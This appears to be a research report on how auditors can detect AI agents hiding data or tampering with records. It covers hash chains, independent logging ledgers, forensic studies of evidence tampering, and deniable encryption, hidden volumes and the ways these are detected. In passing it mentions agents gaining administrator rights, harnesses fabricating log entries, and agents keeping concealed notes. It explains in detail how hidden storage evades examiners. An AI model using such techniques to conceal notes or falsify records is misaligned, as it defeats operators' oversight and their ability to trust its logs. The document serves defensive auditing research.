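The reasoning that a provider returns is easy to overlook because it arrives with the model's answers. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning it receives. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return their full chain of thought, while the providers of Claude and Gemini models return summaries and "thought signatures". Google's documentation, which they consulted in July 2026, describes a signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state. The encrypted items that OpenAI's servers return to Codex serve a similar purpose.

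These encrypted items meet the definition of a storage location because the harness sends them back with later calls. The provider chose the encryption, so they are not concealed state, but an auditor who searches only readable files will miss a place where the model may write at nearly every step.

The auditor can only count these items, note which sessions contain them, and ask the provider to decrypt them or explain how it monitors their content. Gruber and Hilgert describe recovering the reasoning without the provider's help as an open problem. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A summary is therefore a poor basis for concluding that the encrypted text contains nothing of interest.

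### What a hash chain proves

The auditor then has to decide which records to trust. An append-only log accepts new entries and blocks changes to old ones, but someone with enough control over the machine can still rewrite the file, as OpenAI's agents probably could once they had administrator rights. A hash chain makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an audit log in which each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, computed from those two values and the row's content. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

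Small numbers show how this works. Suppose an agent reads a file of 120 bytes, writes a note of 400 bytes and saves a test result of 75 bytes. Let each entry $m_i$ be the number of bytes, start from $h_0 = 1$, and use a toy hash that keeps the last three digits of a sum:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 1000$$

The three hashes are 151, 81 and 586. When the day ends, the log's software sends the last hash to an outside party that the agent cannot reach.

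| What happened | Hashes in the log | Check of the log alone | Check against the outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151, 81, 586 | Passes | Passes |
| Someone later changed 400 to 40 | 151, 81, 586 | Fails at entry 2 | Not needed |
| Someone changed 400 to 40 and recomputed every later hash | 151, 721, 426 | Passes | Fails: the outside copy is 586 |
| The log recorded 40 in the first place | 151, 721, 426 | Passes | Passes: the outside copy is 426 |
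| The log never recorded the note | 151, 756 | Passes | Passes: the outside copy is 756 |

A hash chain alone can detect careless edits, and an outside copy of the last hash also detects a complete rewrite. Neither reveals whether an entry was false or missing from the start.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces these old techniques to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who linked hashes together to prove when documents existed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later designed a log for machines that an attacker might take over. Nobody can change entries written before the takeover without being detected. This would help against an agent that gains extra rights halfway through a task, but it wouldn't protect entries written afterwards.

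*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even an append-only log requires outsiders to trust the operator if the operator controls it. A company checking its own agent may accept this, but a regulator or a victim of the agent's actions may not.

Designers of these systems usually acknowledge the remaining gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the consequence in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the harness of the coding agent aider, then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

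They also had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and a second model repeat the work. Neither model found a framework whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three frameworks kept append-only logs, but their own software wrote them. The other thirteen kept no such logs.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the saved records looked complete.

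### Recording outside the agent's reach

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose having a separate process keep a second record. In their sandbox, this process logged every request to the model and every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this log or reach the model by an unrecorded route. A script then compared the log with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the log was an omission by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or changed.

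In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added rules exempting text that harnesses legitimately write themselves.

They then gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record passed. A one-line fix then closed that gap. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result before it reached the model or the ledger's log of model traffic, so that log recorded the false result. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 cases because it had stored each test program's exit code, which indicates success or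 failure.

This is good evidence for checking short coding runs, none longer than seven minutes. Even for those runs, the ledger is incomplete, because it stores only a success or failure code for the last tool output, not the text. But its list of changed files also helps with the auditor's other job, because it shows where the agent wrote on that machine, so the auditor doesn't have to guess where it could have written. The list cannot show whether a line in one of those files has a hidden meaning.

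Model providers may hold a useful third copy of each model call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator who had altered the ledger could not have changed those copies.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented teaching example to explain why a second record is necessary. An agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

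For any history in which an agent followed its rules, there is a possible history with the same log in which the agent also took one forbidden action and did not log it. An auditor who reads only that log has the same evidence in both cases. Any method the auditor uses that approves the honest history will also approve the dishonest one, so a reliable method must return "undecidable" for both.

Zhao argues that a single well-documented write to a forbidden folder disproves the claim that an agent stored nothing outside its own folder. To support that claim, an auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any such write. A missing record does not settle the question either way. If an authorisation log is lost when a company moves its servers, Zhao argues, the auditor should report the loss separately and not treat the missing record of permission as a violation.

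### How often examiners notice tampering

Digital investigators call efforts to defeat their work anti-forensics. A common classification, from Marcus Rogers of Purdue University, has four parts: hiding data, wiping it, obscuring the trail (for example, with false dates or misleading entries), and attacking the investigator's process or tools. How often investigators detect hidden data depends heavily on how it was hidden, for example in a hidden volume or an altered photograph. The best controlled experiments on examiners concern false trails.

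In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) asked graduate students to alter a disk image so that it looked as if someone had visited a website. Students then received disk images and had to say which were forged. In the data from 14 participants, the students identified every forgery and wrongly flagged one genuine image.

*Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) repeated the idea with images (copies) of a computer's working memory. Students judged 20 of 22 images correctly and accepted the other two, both forgeries, as genuine. Teams of professionals made 183 judgements, accepting 16 forgeries and rejecting 8 genuine images. If about half of the images they saw were forged, as in the pool, they caught roughly 83% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged about 9% of the genuine images.

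Readers of agent records do much worse. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Part of the difference comes from the study design, since Dai and colleagues used only alterations subtle enough that a strong model could not identify them when it saw both versions. The material also differs, because a website visit leaves traces in several parts of a disk that a forger has to make consistent, while an agent's transcript is a single account in one file, with little else to check it against.

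Tampering on a running computer leaves further traces. In *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), ten students had two weeks to make two events on a Windows machine appear to have happened in reverse order. The tools they used to change the dates also left evidence, which many of the students then tried to remove. With so few participants, the study helps explain why tampering is difficult but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

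These results come from exercises in which everyone knew that some of the evidence might be forged. A speaker in Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments* explains that researchers use such exercises because successful forgeries in real cases go unnoticed and so cannot be studied. In ordinary casework, according to Schneider and colleagues, examiners commonly conclude that tampering is improbable if there are no clear signs of it, it would have taken a lot of effort, and the suspect had neither the motive nor the skill. That reasoning is weaker for an agent, which may have the skill and can easily spend hours on the task.

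None of these experiments measured how often examiners notice wiping or attacks on their tools. Simple deletion often fails, as OpenClaw's renamed transcripts show. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript, which could mean that someone edited the transcript. The test is sensible, but with the default settings it may work for only a day before OpenClaw deletes the log. Such a gap can also have an innocent cause, as SWE-agent's missing replies show. Tools may become the weaker point as investigators start using language models to read long transcripts, because the agent under investigation wrote much of the text the models read.

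### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that an amendment passed in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, so the duty would probably apply to one that screens job applicants but not to one that maintains an invoicing program.

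Companies that use high-risk systems will also have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *Record-Keeping*. They could not rely on settings like OpenClaw's 24 hours or OpenAI's default of storing model responses for 30 days. Zhao criticizes Article 12 for requiring logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Two technical standards on AI logging, one international and one European, were nearly final in September 2026.

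## Searching for encrypted containers and hidden volumes

An auditor who starts after something has gone wrong may have only patchy logs and a single copy of the agent's disk. From one such copy, a digital forensics examiner can often find an encrypted container, a file or disk area that opens like a separate drive once someone enters the password. It is much harder to tell whether the container also holds a second, hidden set of files.

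### What deniability means

With ordinary encryption, if Alice hands over her message and key, anyone can check that they match the ciphertext (the encrypted text), and normally no other message would match. In *Deniable Encryption*, Canetti, Dwork and colleagues (1997) asked whether Alice could claim to have sent a different message and still pass this check. Suppose she encrypts a message $m_1$ using a random number $r$ to get the ciphertext $c = E(m_1, r)$, and an adversary later demands both the message and the number. The scheme is deniable if Alice can compute a fake number $r'$ that makes $c$ look like an honest encryption of a harmless message $m_2$.

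The definition puts a number on "look like". A scheme is $\delta$-deniable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results when Alice is lying as when she is honest:

$$\left|\Pr[D(m_2, r', E(m_1, r)) = 1] - \Pr[D(m_2, r, E(m_2, r)) = 1]\right| < \delta$$

In the main scheme that Canetti and colleagues built, Alice sends either random data or data that only looks random, and only the intended receiver has the secret needed to tell which. If she sent the kind that only looks random, she can claim afterwards that it was random. The length of the ciphertext grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the adversary's advantage, so cutting that advantage from 1% to 0.01% makes the ciphertext a hundred times longer.

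Anderson, Needham and Shamir (1998) pursued the same goal for stored files in *The Steganographic File System*. Their system opens a file for anyone who gives its name and password. Someone who has neither and cannot guess them gets "no information about whether the file is present", even with complete access to the hardware and software. A user under pressure could reveal seventeen passwords and withhold an eighteenth. An examiner would see that the system was installed and could know exactly how it worked, but could not prove that an eighteenth password existed.

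"The Steganographic File System" describes two designs. The first mixes each secret file into several random-looking cover files. The second fills the disk with random bits and scatters encrypted blocks across it, at positions computed from the file's name and password. New blocks sometimes overwrite old ones. On a disk with a million blocks, these collisions begin after little more than a thousand writes, so the system has to keep several copies of each block. With four copies, the disk can hold only about 7% of its size before it loses every copy of some block. At that rate, one megabyte of secrets needs about 14 megabytes of random-looking space. An examiner can easily notice that much random data, even if they can't show what it contains.

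The hidden volume is a more practical design, best known from the free program TrueCrypt and its successor VeraCrypt. *Towards Designing A Secure Plausibly Deniable System for Mobile Devices* (Chen, 2020) describes how it works. The disk is first filled with random data. An ordinary outer volume covers the whole disk, and the owner keeps harmless files there. A hidden volume with a different password starts at a secret point towards the end of the disk, in what appears to be the outer volume's free space. If forced to reveal a password, the owner gives the outer one. The examiner then sees harmless files and free space full of random data, just as in a container with no hidden volume.

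The disguise works because no known practical method can distinguish a good cipher's output from random bits without the key. Chen points out that it protects the owner only against a single inspection, since copies made on different dates would show the supposedly free space changing.

### Signatures and randomness tests

Many file formats begin with a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the type, so software can sort much of a disk automatically. A TrueCrypt container has no signature anywhere. Forensics Wiki lists this as one of the usual signs of a container, along with a size that is a multiple of 512 bytes, a length of at least 19 kilobytes, and contents that pass a test for randomness. About one file in 512 would be a multiple of 512 bytes by chance, and more would be where software pads its files to whole disk sectors.

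The commonest randomness test is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. If $f_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$, the entropy in bits per byte is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} f_i \log_2 f_i$$

Take a sample of 16 bytes in which one value appears eight times, another four times, and two others twice each. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 3 = 1.75$$

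If all 256 values are equally common, $H$ reaches its maximum of 8. Short samples score lower even when they are perfectly random, because some values turn up more often than others by luck. For a few thousand random bytes or more, the expected score is about

$$8 - \frac{255}{2n \ln 2}$$

where $n$ is the number of bytes. That comes to 7.955 for 4,096 bytes, a common size for a cluster, the unit in which a disk allocates space.

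Weston and Wolthusen (2013), in *Forensic Entropy Analysis of Microsoft Windows Storage Volumes*, measured exactly this average both for clusters from TrueCrypt containers and for clusters from archives made with 7-Zip, an ordinary compression program.

They also used the chi-square test, which compares the number of times each byte value appears, $N_i$, with the number expected if all values were equally common, $E = n/256$:

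$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{(N_i - E)^2}{E}$$

Random data should score about 255.

| Data | Mean entropy (bits per byte) | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 music files | 7.967 | 9,984 or more |
| Whole 7-Zip archives | 7.999 | 256 on average |
| Whole TrueCrypt containers | 8.000 | 254 on average |
| Single clusters from 7-Zip archives | 7.955 | 254 on average |
| Single clusters from TrueCrypt containers | 7.955 | 255 on average |

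Music files have almost as much entropy as random data, but the chi-square test easily separates them from encrypted data. It does not separate 7-Zip archives from encrypted containers, because their scores overlap: whole archives scored between 190 and 324, and whole containers between 204 and 322. Compression removes patterns, so a very good compressor leaves almost none for a test to find.

An examiner can open a complete archive with the right program, so tests for telling compressed data from encrypted data matter more for fragments, such as the remains of deleted files. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) compared several tests on fragments of between 512 bytes and 8 kilobytes. For 2-kilobyte fragments, the entropy of nearly every compressed format they plotted overlapped with that of encrypted data. A neural network they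 trained did better, with an accuracy of about 82% on the smallest fragments and 92% on the largest. Those figures exclude xz, which compresses so well that every method they tried was right only about half the time on 2-kilobyte fragments, no better than guessing. They advise against basing automatic security decisions on any one of these tests.

Wiping a disk can also leave random data behind. Windows includes a command that overwrites free space with zeros, then ones, then random data. *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (Czeskis, St. Hilaire et al., 2008) used it to prepare a disk for one experiment. If an examiner had later found random data in that free space, it would have come from routine cleaning.

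Unused space elsewhere on a disk can sometimes help the search. When a file does not fill its last cluster, the remainder, called slack space, may still hold older data. Weston and Wolthusen compressed the slack space from several dozen Windows installations. It typically shrank by 65% to 75% on installations that had been in use for some time, but by only 57% on a disk they had filled with random data before installing Windows. They suggest investigating any installation where it shrinks by less than 60%. Free space had no typical value because it depended on what the disk had held earlier. One volunteer's files were on a disk previously used for films or music, and the free space reflected those old contents.

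Even a perfect randomness test could not detect a hidden volume inside an encrypted container, because the container's free space is random by design and the test would give the same result with or without the volume.

### Traces outside the hidden volume

Czeskis and colleagues used a TrueCrypt hidden volume as an ordinary person might, on a computer running Windows Vista. They then closed the volume and searched the rest of the machine, without trying to break the encryption. They allowed themselves only one look at the disk, which is the hardest case for an examiner.

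Windows automatically created shortcuts to recently opened files, including files on the hidden volume. A shortcut stores the file's name, its dates and the serial number of the volume it came from. An examiner can ask the owner to open every volume, then compare their serial numbers with those in the shortcuts. If a shortcut's serial number matches none of them, the owner has used a volume they did not open for the examiner. That volume could be a lost memory stick, but the file names in the shortcuts may help show whether it is.

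Microsoft Word had saved recovery copies of open documents on the main disk. When the user closed a document, Word deleted its recovery copy but did not overwrite it. The researchers edited seven copies of a test document, and a free recovery program restored most of them in full. Half were still recoverable after a restart. Google Desktop, a search program, had kept several earlier versions of another hidden document, and a search for any word in it brought them up.

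These results apply to TrueCrypt 5.1a. Version 6.0, released in July 2008, let users hide a whole operating system, so that recovery files and shortcuts could stay inside the hidden area. One of its developers told Dark Reading (*TrueCrypt*) that, as far as the developers knew, the new version solved all the problems. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the study, thought some leaks probably remained, and wrote in *TrueCrypt's Deniable File System* (2008) that he "wouldn't trust it". The research team had not tested version 6.0, so his doubt was a prediction, though a reasonable one given the earlier results.

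Windows can also keep old copies of the container itself. *Detecting Hidden Encrypted Volumes* (2010) describes recovering several past versions from one disk image, because Windows Vista and 7 stored them as "shadow copies". The changes between versions revealed hidden volumes and let the researchers estimate their size. An examiner with only one copy of a disk should therefore check it for backups to compare.

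On phones and other devices with flash memory, hidden volumes can leave traces in the memory chip itself. Chen, Chen and Shi (2022), in *The Block-based Mobile PDE Systems Are Not Secure*, built a test device with VeraCrypt on it and read the chip's raw contents. A flash chip cannot overwrite a small piece of data in place, so the storage device's controller writes each new version to a fresh location. The controller does not distinguish between outer and hidden volumes. If the owner saves a small public file and then a small hidden one, the two can be stored side by side in the same 128-kilobyte block. Neither VeraCrypt nor the operating system can correct this, because the controller manages the chip independently.

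With the outer password, the researchers could decrypt some pages of such a block but not others. They argue that on a device without a hidden volume, either every page in a full block should decrypt or none should. They found two other patterns that pointed to a hidden volume, including blocks of undecryptable data with obsolete pages scattered through them. They also tested stegfs, a steganographic file system, and found public and random data mixed together where they expected one to follow the other.

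The experiments confirm that such traces exist, but they provide no false positive rate because the researchers reasoned about what a clean device would show and did not report testing one. They built their own device because commercial phones seal the memory and its controller into one package. Reading raw flash from a real phone is possible but requires special equipment or access to a test connection on the circuit board.

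### United States v. Doe

A Florida case tested what an examiner can say after finding none of these traces. In October 2010, officers investigating child sexual abuse images seized two laptops and five external drives from a suspect's hotel room. FBI examiners copied more than five terabytes of data and found that the drives were encrypted with TrueCrypt, but could not recover any files. They found two passwords, but neither revealed anything.

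A grand jury ordered the suspect, whom the court called John Doe, to decrypt the drives, and he refused. At a hearing in April 2011, prosecutors presented a sample of meaningless characters as the encrypted data they wanted. Doe, who had no lawyer at the hearing, asked the forensic examiner whether the drives might be empty. The examiner conceded that blank space would look like random characters too. When asked why he thought some parts still held data, the examiner answered, "We couldn't get into them, so we can't make that call." The judge held Doe in contempt anyway, and Doe spent about eight months in custody.

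In February 2012, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision. Its opinion, *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Duces Tecum Dated March 25, 2011* (Tjoflat, 2012), treats forced decryption as testimony, which the Fifth Amendment protects if it could incriminate the speaker. Prosecutors could have overcome that protection by showing that they already knew, with "reasonable particularity", that the files existed and that Doe could open them. They knew only that the drives were large and encrypted. "Random characters are not files," the court wrote. The court also rejected the suggestion that anyone who encrypts a drive must be hiding something, and compared the drives to a vault that might be empty.

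The opinion distinguishes two cases in which courts had ordered decryption. In one, border officers had looked through the suspect's drive while it was unlocked and seen a file's name. In the other, prosecutors had a recorded phone call in which the suspect said the material was on her laptop. Both courts relied on evidence from outside the encrypted data, as did Czeskis and colleagues, who used shortcuts and recovery files. Even the flash experiments depended on where the hidden data lay and what was next to it. No one in these examples identified a hidden volume by analysing its contents.

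### How far this carries over to agents

All of this evidence concerns people's devices, and a company that runs an agent is in a much stronger position than a police force or a border guard. Canetti and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot read Alice's memory, and Chen assumes that nobody catches the owner while the hidden volume is open. A company can keep transcripts of everything its agent reads and writes, watch it at any moment, and search its own machine without a court order. An agent that opened a hidden volume under those conditions could hardly deny that the volume existed.

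Passwords are also harder to keep secret for an agent than for a person, who can memorise them. An agent that needs to reopen a container in a later session must normally leave the password where that session can find it, so an auditor who has the disk, the memory notes and the transcripts may have the password too. These records would not help if the agent had left the password with an outside service, or if training had made the model likely to produce the same password again.

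The operator's greatest advantage is that it can require every file on the agent's machine to open in a known format or have a recorded origin, and can remove any file that fails. Deniable storage works only where random data has an innocent explanation that the examiner has to accept. Under this rule, the auditor does not need to prove that a container has a hidden volume, because an unexplained container is already a violation. The rule also avoids the problem, raised by Czeskis and colleagues, that people who have no hidden volume cannot prove it.

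Such a rule is harder to enforce than to write, because agents handle many compressed and encrypted files in ordinary work. They install software packages, open PDFs and office documents, edit images and unpack backups, and most of these formats use compression. Model providers also add encrypted items. Most of the files that METR decoded from the agents' message board were compressed archives, and very few were encrypted. An alarm based on entropy alone would probably have flagged many of the archives along with the encrypted files.

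It makes more sense to check file formats before running randomness tests. The auditor's software can try to open every file, compare downloaded packages with their published versions, and list the encrypted items that the provider is known to create. Randomness tests can then help sort the remaining files, and the agent's records may show which program wrote each one. This search leaves fewer files to investigate, but it can miss hidden data because a file that opens correctly can still contain an encrypted attachment or a disguised message.

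Entropy tests also work better on large containers than on short notes. For example, a filter that looks for scores near 8 bits per byte would miss the line of 400 random-looking characters in the invoicing agent's project folder, whatever it contained, because a text encoding that uses 64 different characters cannot score above $\log_2 64 = 6$. An auditor could decode the line first, but that would leave only 300 bytes, too few for a randomness test to identify as encrypted with any confidence. The private notes in the hangman study were about that short, so an agent may not need a hidden volume.

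Agents may not leave as many accidental traces as Windows users did in 2008. An agent on a Linux server does not normally use Word or Google Desktop, and a company that rents cloud computers usually cannot read their flash chips. But creating and opening a container requires running a program, and a separate log like the one Dai and colleagues built could show that encryption software had run even if the container looked like random data.

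## Comparing copies of storage over time

An examiner can compare copies of a disk from two dates to check whether supposedly free space has changed. Suppose the owner of a VeraCrypt container has revealed the outer password, and the files in the outer volume are the same on both dates. If thousands of blocks (the small fixed-size units in which a disk stores data) in the supposedly empty space hold different random data in the later copy, a hidden volume is the most likely explanation, and the examiner can infer this without decrypting any of them. Chakraborti, Chen and Sion (2018) point out in *DataLair* that the owner can convincingly deny having a hidden volume only if they can attribute every change on the disk to ordinary use.

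The owner of a storage device can sometimes explain why its free blocks differ between two copies. Programs create temporary files and delete them, which leaves new data in blocks that were free when each copy was made. An examiner therefore needs to know what changes ordinary use produces.

### Three kinds of observer

Research on deniable storage classifies observers by how often they can look at a device. Fredrickson, Barker and Long (2021), in *A Multiple Snapshot Attack on Deniable Storage Systems*, describe three:

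- A single-snapshot observer sees the device once, as the FBI examiners in the Florida case did.
- A multiple-snapshot observer sees it on two or more occasions and can compare the copies. For example, border officers might copy a journalist's laptop when the journalist enters a country and again on the way out.
- A continuous observer sees every write as it happens. On someone else's computer, this would probably require spyware.

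### The 2021 snapshot experiment

Researchers had warned for years about observers who compare multiple snapshots of a disk, but according to Fredrickson and colleagues, nobody had published a working attack. Fredrickson and colleagues attacked Artifice, a system that hides data in a disk's free space. Like the steganographic file system of 1998, Artifice scatters several copies of each hidden block at random, because ordinary writes may destroy some of them. Ordinary file systems tend to write a file's blocks next to each other, so hidden writes should show up as isolated changes.

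Suppose an examiner compares two snapshots of a disk with ten blocks, writing 1 for each block that changed and 0 for each that did not. If the owner only saved a file in blocks 2 to 5 between the snapshots, the result is 0111100000. If the owner also used a hidden volume, which wrote to blocks 7 and 10, the result is 0111101001.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
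| Ordinary use only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a hidden volume | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first record has one run of changes, four blocks long. The second has three runs, of lengths 4, 1 and 1, so two-thirds of its runs are single blocks.

Random writes produce more isolated changes as the free space grows. If $k$ changes fall at random among $n$ blocks, the chance that no two are neighbours is

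$$\binom{n-k+1}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For three changes among ten blocks, this is 56/120, or 47%. For three among a thousand, it is 99.4%.

To learn what ordinary use looks like, the researchers took 53 snapshots of one desktop computer's 1-terabyte drive over several months. The computer ran Ubuntu Linux and used the common ext4 file system. Comparing the snapshots gave them 52 change records, too few to train a classifier, so they used them to simulate many more disks. Each simulated disk had 100 gigabytes of free space and 25 gigabytes of ordinary changes. They added the writes of a hidden volume to some of the disks, with six copies of every hidden block.

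The classifier was a simple logistic regression on one measurement, the share of runs that were one block long. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulated disks, half of them with hidden volumes, and tested it on 2,500 others, 5% of them with hidden volumes. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

| Size of hidden volume | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 GB | 0.680 | 0.004 |
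| 0.5 GB | 0.937 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 GB | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| 1 GB | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| 1.25 GB | 1.000 | 0.004 |

For the smallest size, the classifier found about 85 of the 125 hidden volumes in a test set and wrongly flagged about nine of the 2,375 clean disks. The rarer hidden volumes are, the less an examiner should trust such an alarm.

The low false positive rate comes from simulated clean disks that were all based on one person's drive, so the experiment can't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag a busy server or a computer with a different file system. Fredrickson and colleagues reasonably expect the method to work on those systems too, because no widely used file system writes blocks at random, but they did not test this. The hidden volumes were also simulated, and the recall figures assume 25 gigabytes of ordinary changes. With more ordinary activity, a hidden volume of the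 same size would be harder to find.

The suggestion that the attack works on most deniable storage systems seems too broad. A VeraCrypt hidden volume contains an ordinary file system, so many of its changes should come in longer runs. An examiner would have to rely on the changes being in free space, which this classifier did not consider.

Some storage designs are meant to keep data hidden even from someone who compares copies of the storage, but the earlier ones were about a hundred times slower at accessing ordinary files than the design Chakraborti and colleagues built. Fredrickson and colleagues also note that the fully random writes some of these systems make are unusual.

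### Watching every write

An attacker who watches storage continuously can defeat a design that withstands occasional snapshots. *Traffic Analysis Attacks on a Continuously-Observable Steganographic File System* (Troncoso, Diaz and colleagues, 2007) showed this for a system whose designers had claimed perfect security against such an attacker. The system's software rewrites random blocks whenever the user is idle, and it moves a file's blocks to new random places each time the user updates the file.

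Updating a file still touches all its blocks within a short time. At the next update, the software has to return to the places where it left them, and it again does so within a short time. An observer can look for groups of blocks that change close together on two occasions. In a half-full store, updating a four-block file almost always takes no more than 29 consecutive writes. If the store has 10,000 blocks, the chance that two random stretches of 29 writes have four or more blocks in common is at most

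$$\binom{29}{4}\left(\frac{29}{10\,000}\right)^4 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-6}$$

In simulations, the attack found more than 99% of hidden files after two updates. For files of two or three blocks, fewer than 2% of its findings were false, and for files of four to ten blocks none were. Single-block files were harder to find because they form no group, so the observer has to follow one block through many moves. Troncoso and colleagues found all of these files without false alarms only if each accounted for more than about one write in 2,500. In response, *A Framework for the Analysis of Mix-Based Steganographic File Systems* (Diaz, Troncoso and Preneel, 2008) outlines a design that shuffles files more thoroughly.

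Continuous monitoring also catches changes that someone makes and then undoes between two snapshots. Pennington, Strunk and colleagues (2003), in *Storage-based Intrusion Detection*, put this monitoring inside a file server, where an intruder who controls another computer on the network can't switch it off. Their rules would have exposed 15 of the 18 tools they examined that intruders used after breaking into a machine, mostly because the tools replaced system programs. The other three changed no stored files, so a restart would have removed them. To survive a restart, an intruder had to write something to disk, where the server could detect it. Likewise, an agent's notes can survive a restart only if the agent writes them to disk, where the server can detect them, or keeps them with an outside service.

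The rules worked well because they covered files that should rarely change. In two months of activity on a real desktop, almost all the false alarms came from routine maintenance, such as software upgrades and a user list that a central server replaced every night. A looser rule, which flagged files whose dates had moved backwards, raised many false alarms because unpacking an archive also moves dates backwards.

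### Versioning an agent's files

A company that runs an agent can observe its own machines continuously by logging every write and saving a version of every file after every step. Even daily copies would help. For example, a copy of OpenAI's message board from 18 July would have helped METR check whether agents altered the board when they regained administrator rights the next day.

Some agent software already keeps such versions. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds an agent's memory from append-only files and periodically saves those files in git, a version-control program. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) also keeps an agent's reasoning and memory in git, so a reviewer can compare two runs line by line. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) takes a separate git snapshot at every step that modifies files. Its designers added these snapshots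 because their edit log covered only changes made through the agent's own editing tools, and commands can change files too.

These systems don't record everything an agent stores. By default, git skips any file that matches the project's ignore rules. Periodic saving misses a note that an agent writes and deletes between two saves, and even a snapshot after every step misses a file that a single command creates and removes. None of these systems covers accounts with outside services.

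The harder problem is that many changes are legitimate. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined a sample of commits (saved batches of changes) that developers had made with Claude Code. The typical commit added one file, but the average was 18 and the largest added about 10,700. Another commit deleted nearly 2,000 files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which preparing and building a copy of the Linux kernel and making a few changes to it left more than 100,000 files to save.

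An auditor can explain many of these changes without reading them. Software can check downloaded packages, and it can rebuild program files from their source code and compare the results, although a rebuild doesn't always produce identical bytes. The auditor then has to link the remaining changes to the agent's task. If the invoicing agent was asked to fix tax rounding, an edit to the tax code is easy to explain, but a new line of 400 random-looking characters in a project file is not. The saved versions would at least show when the line first appeared and whether it changed after particular tasks.

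Experiments by Zhong and colleagues give some idea of how well a reader can judge such changes. They built a file system called YoloFS, which lists every file a command has created, changed or deleted and lets the agent undo those changes. They then gave Claude Code 11 routine tasks in which a command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without the lists, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With the lists, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

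Claude also saw the changes in the remaining three tasks but accepted them. In one, a script copied a program to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of the process. A complete list of changes doesn't help if the reviewer accepts a plausible but wrong explanation for them.

These were also easy conditions for a reviewer. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so the lists were short, and the scripts that did the damage were not written to look harmless. An agent could hide a note in a change that the task required. The note could also be small enough to fit in a single block, like those in the hangman study, whereas the smallest hidden volume in the 2021 experiment held 0.25 gigabytes.

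### Provenance for agent memory

Versioning records what changed, while provenance records where a piece of information came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every entry in an agent's memory carry its source, time, author, supporting evidence and update history, along with a note of how the agent transformed the source, for example by summarising it. Many existing memory systems can't supply the update history. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) explains that systems that update an entry as soon as new information arrives usually overwrite the old value. The design it proposes keeps replaced values and records what replaced them.

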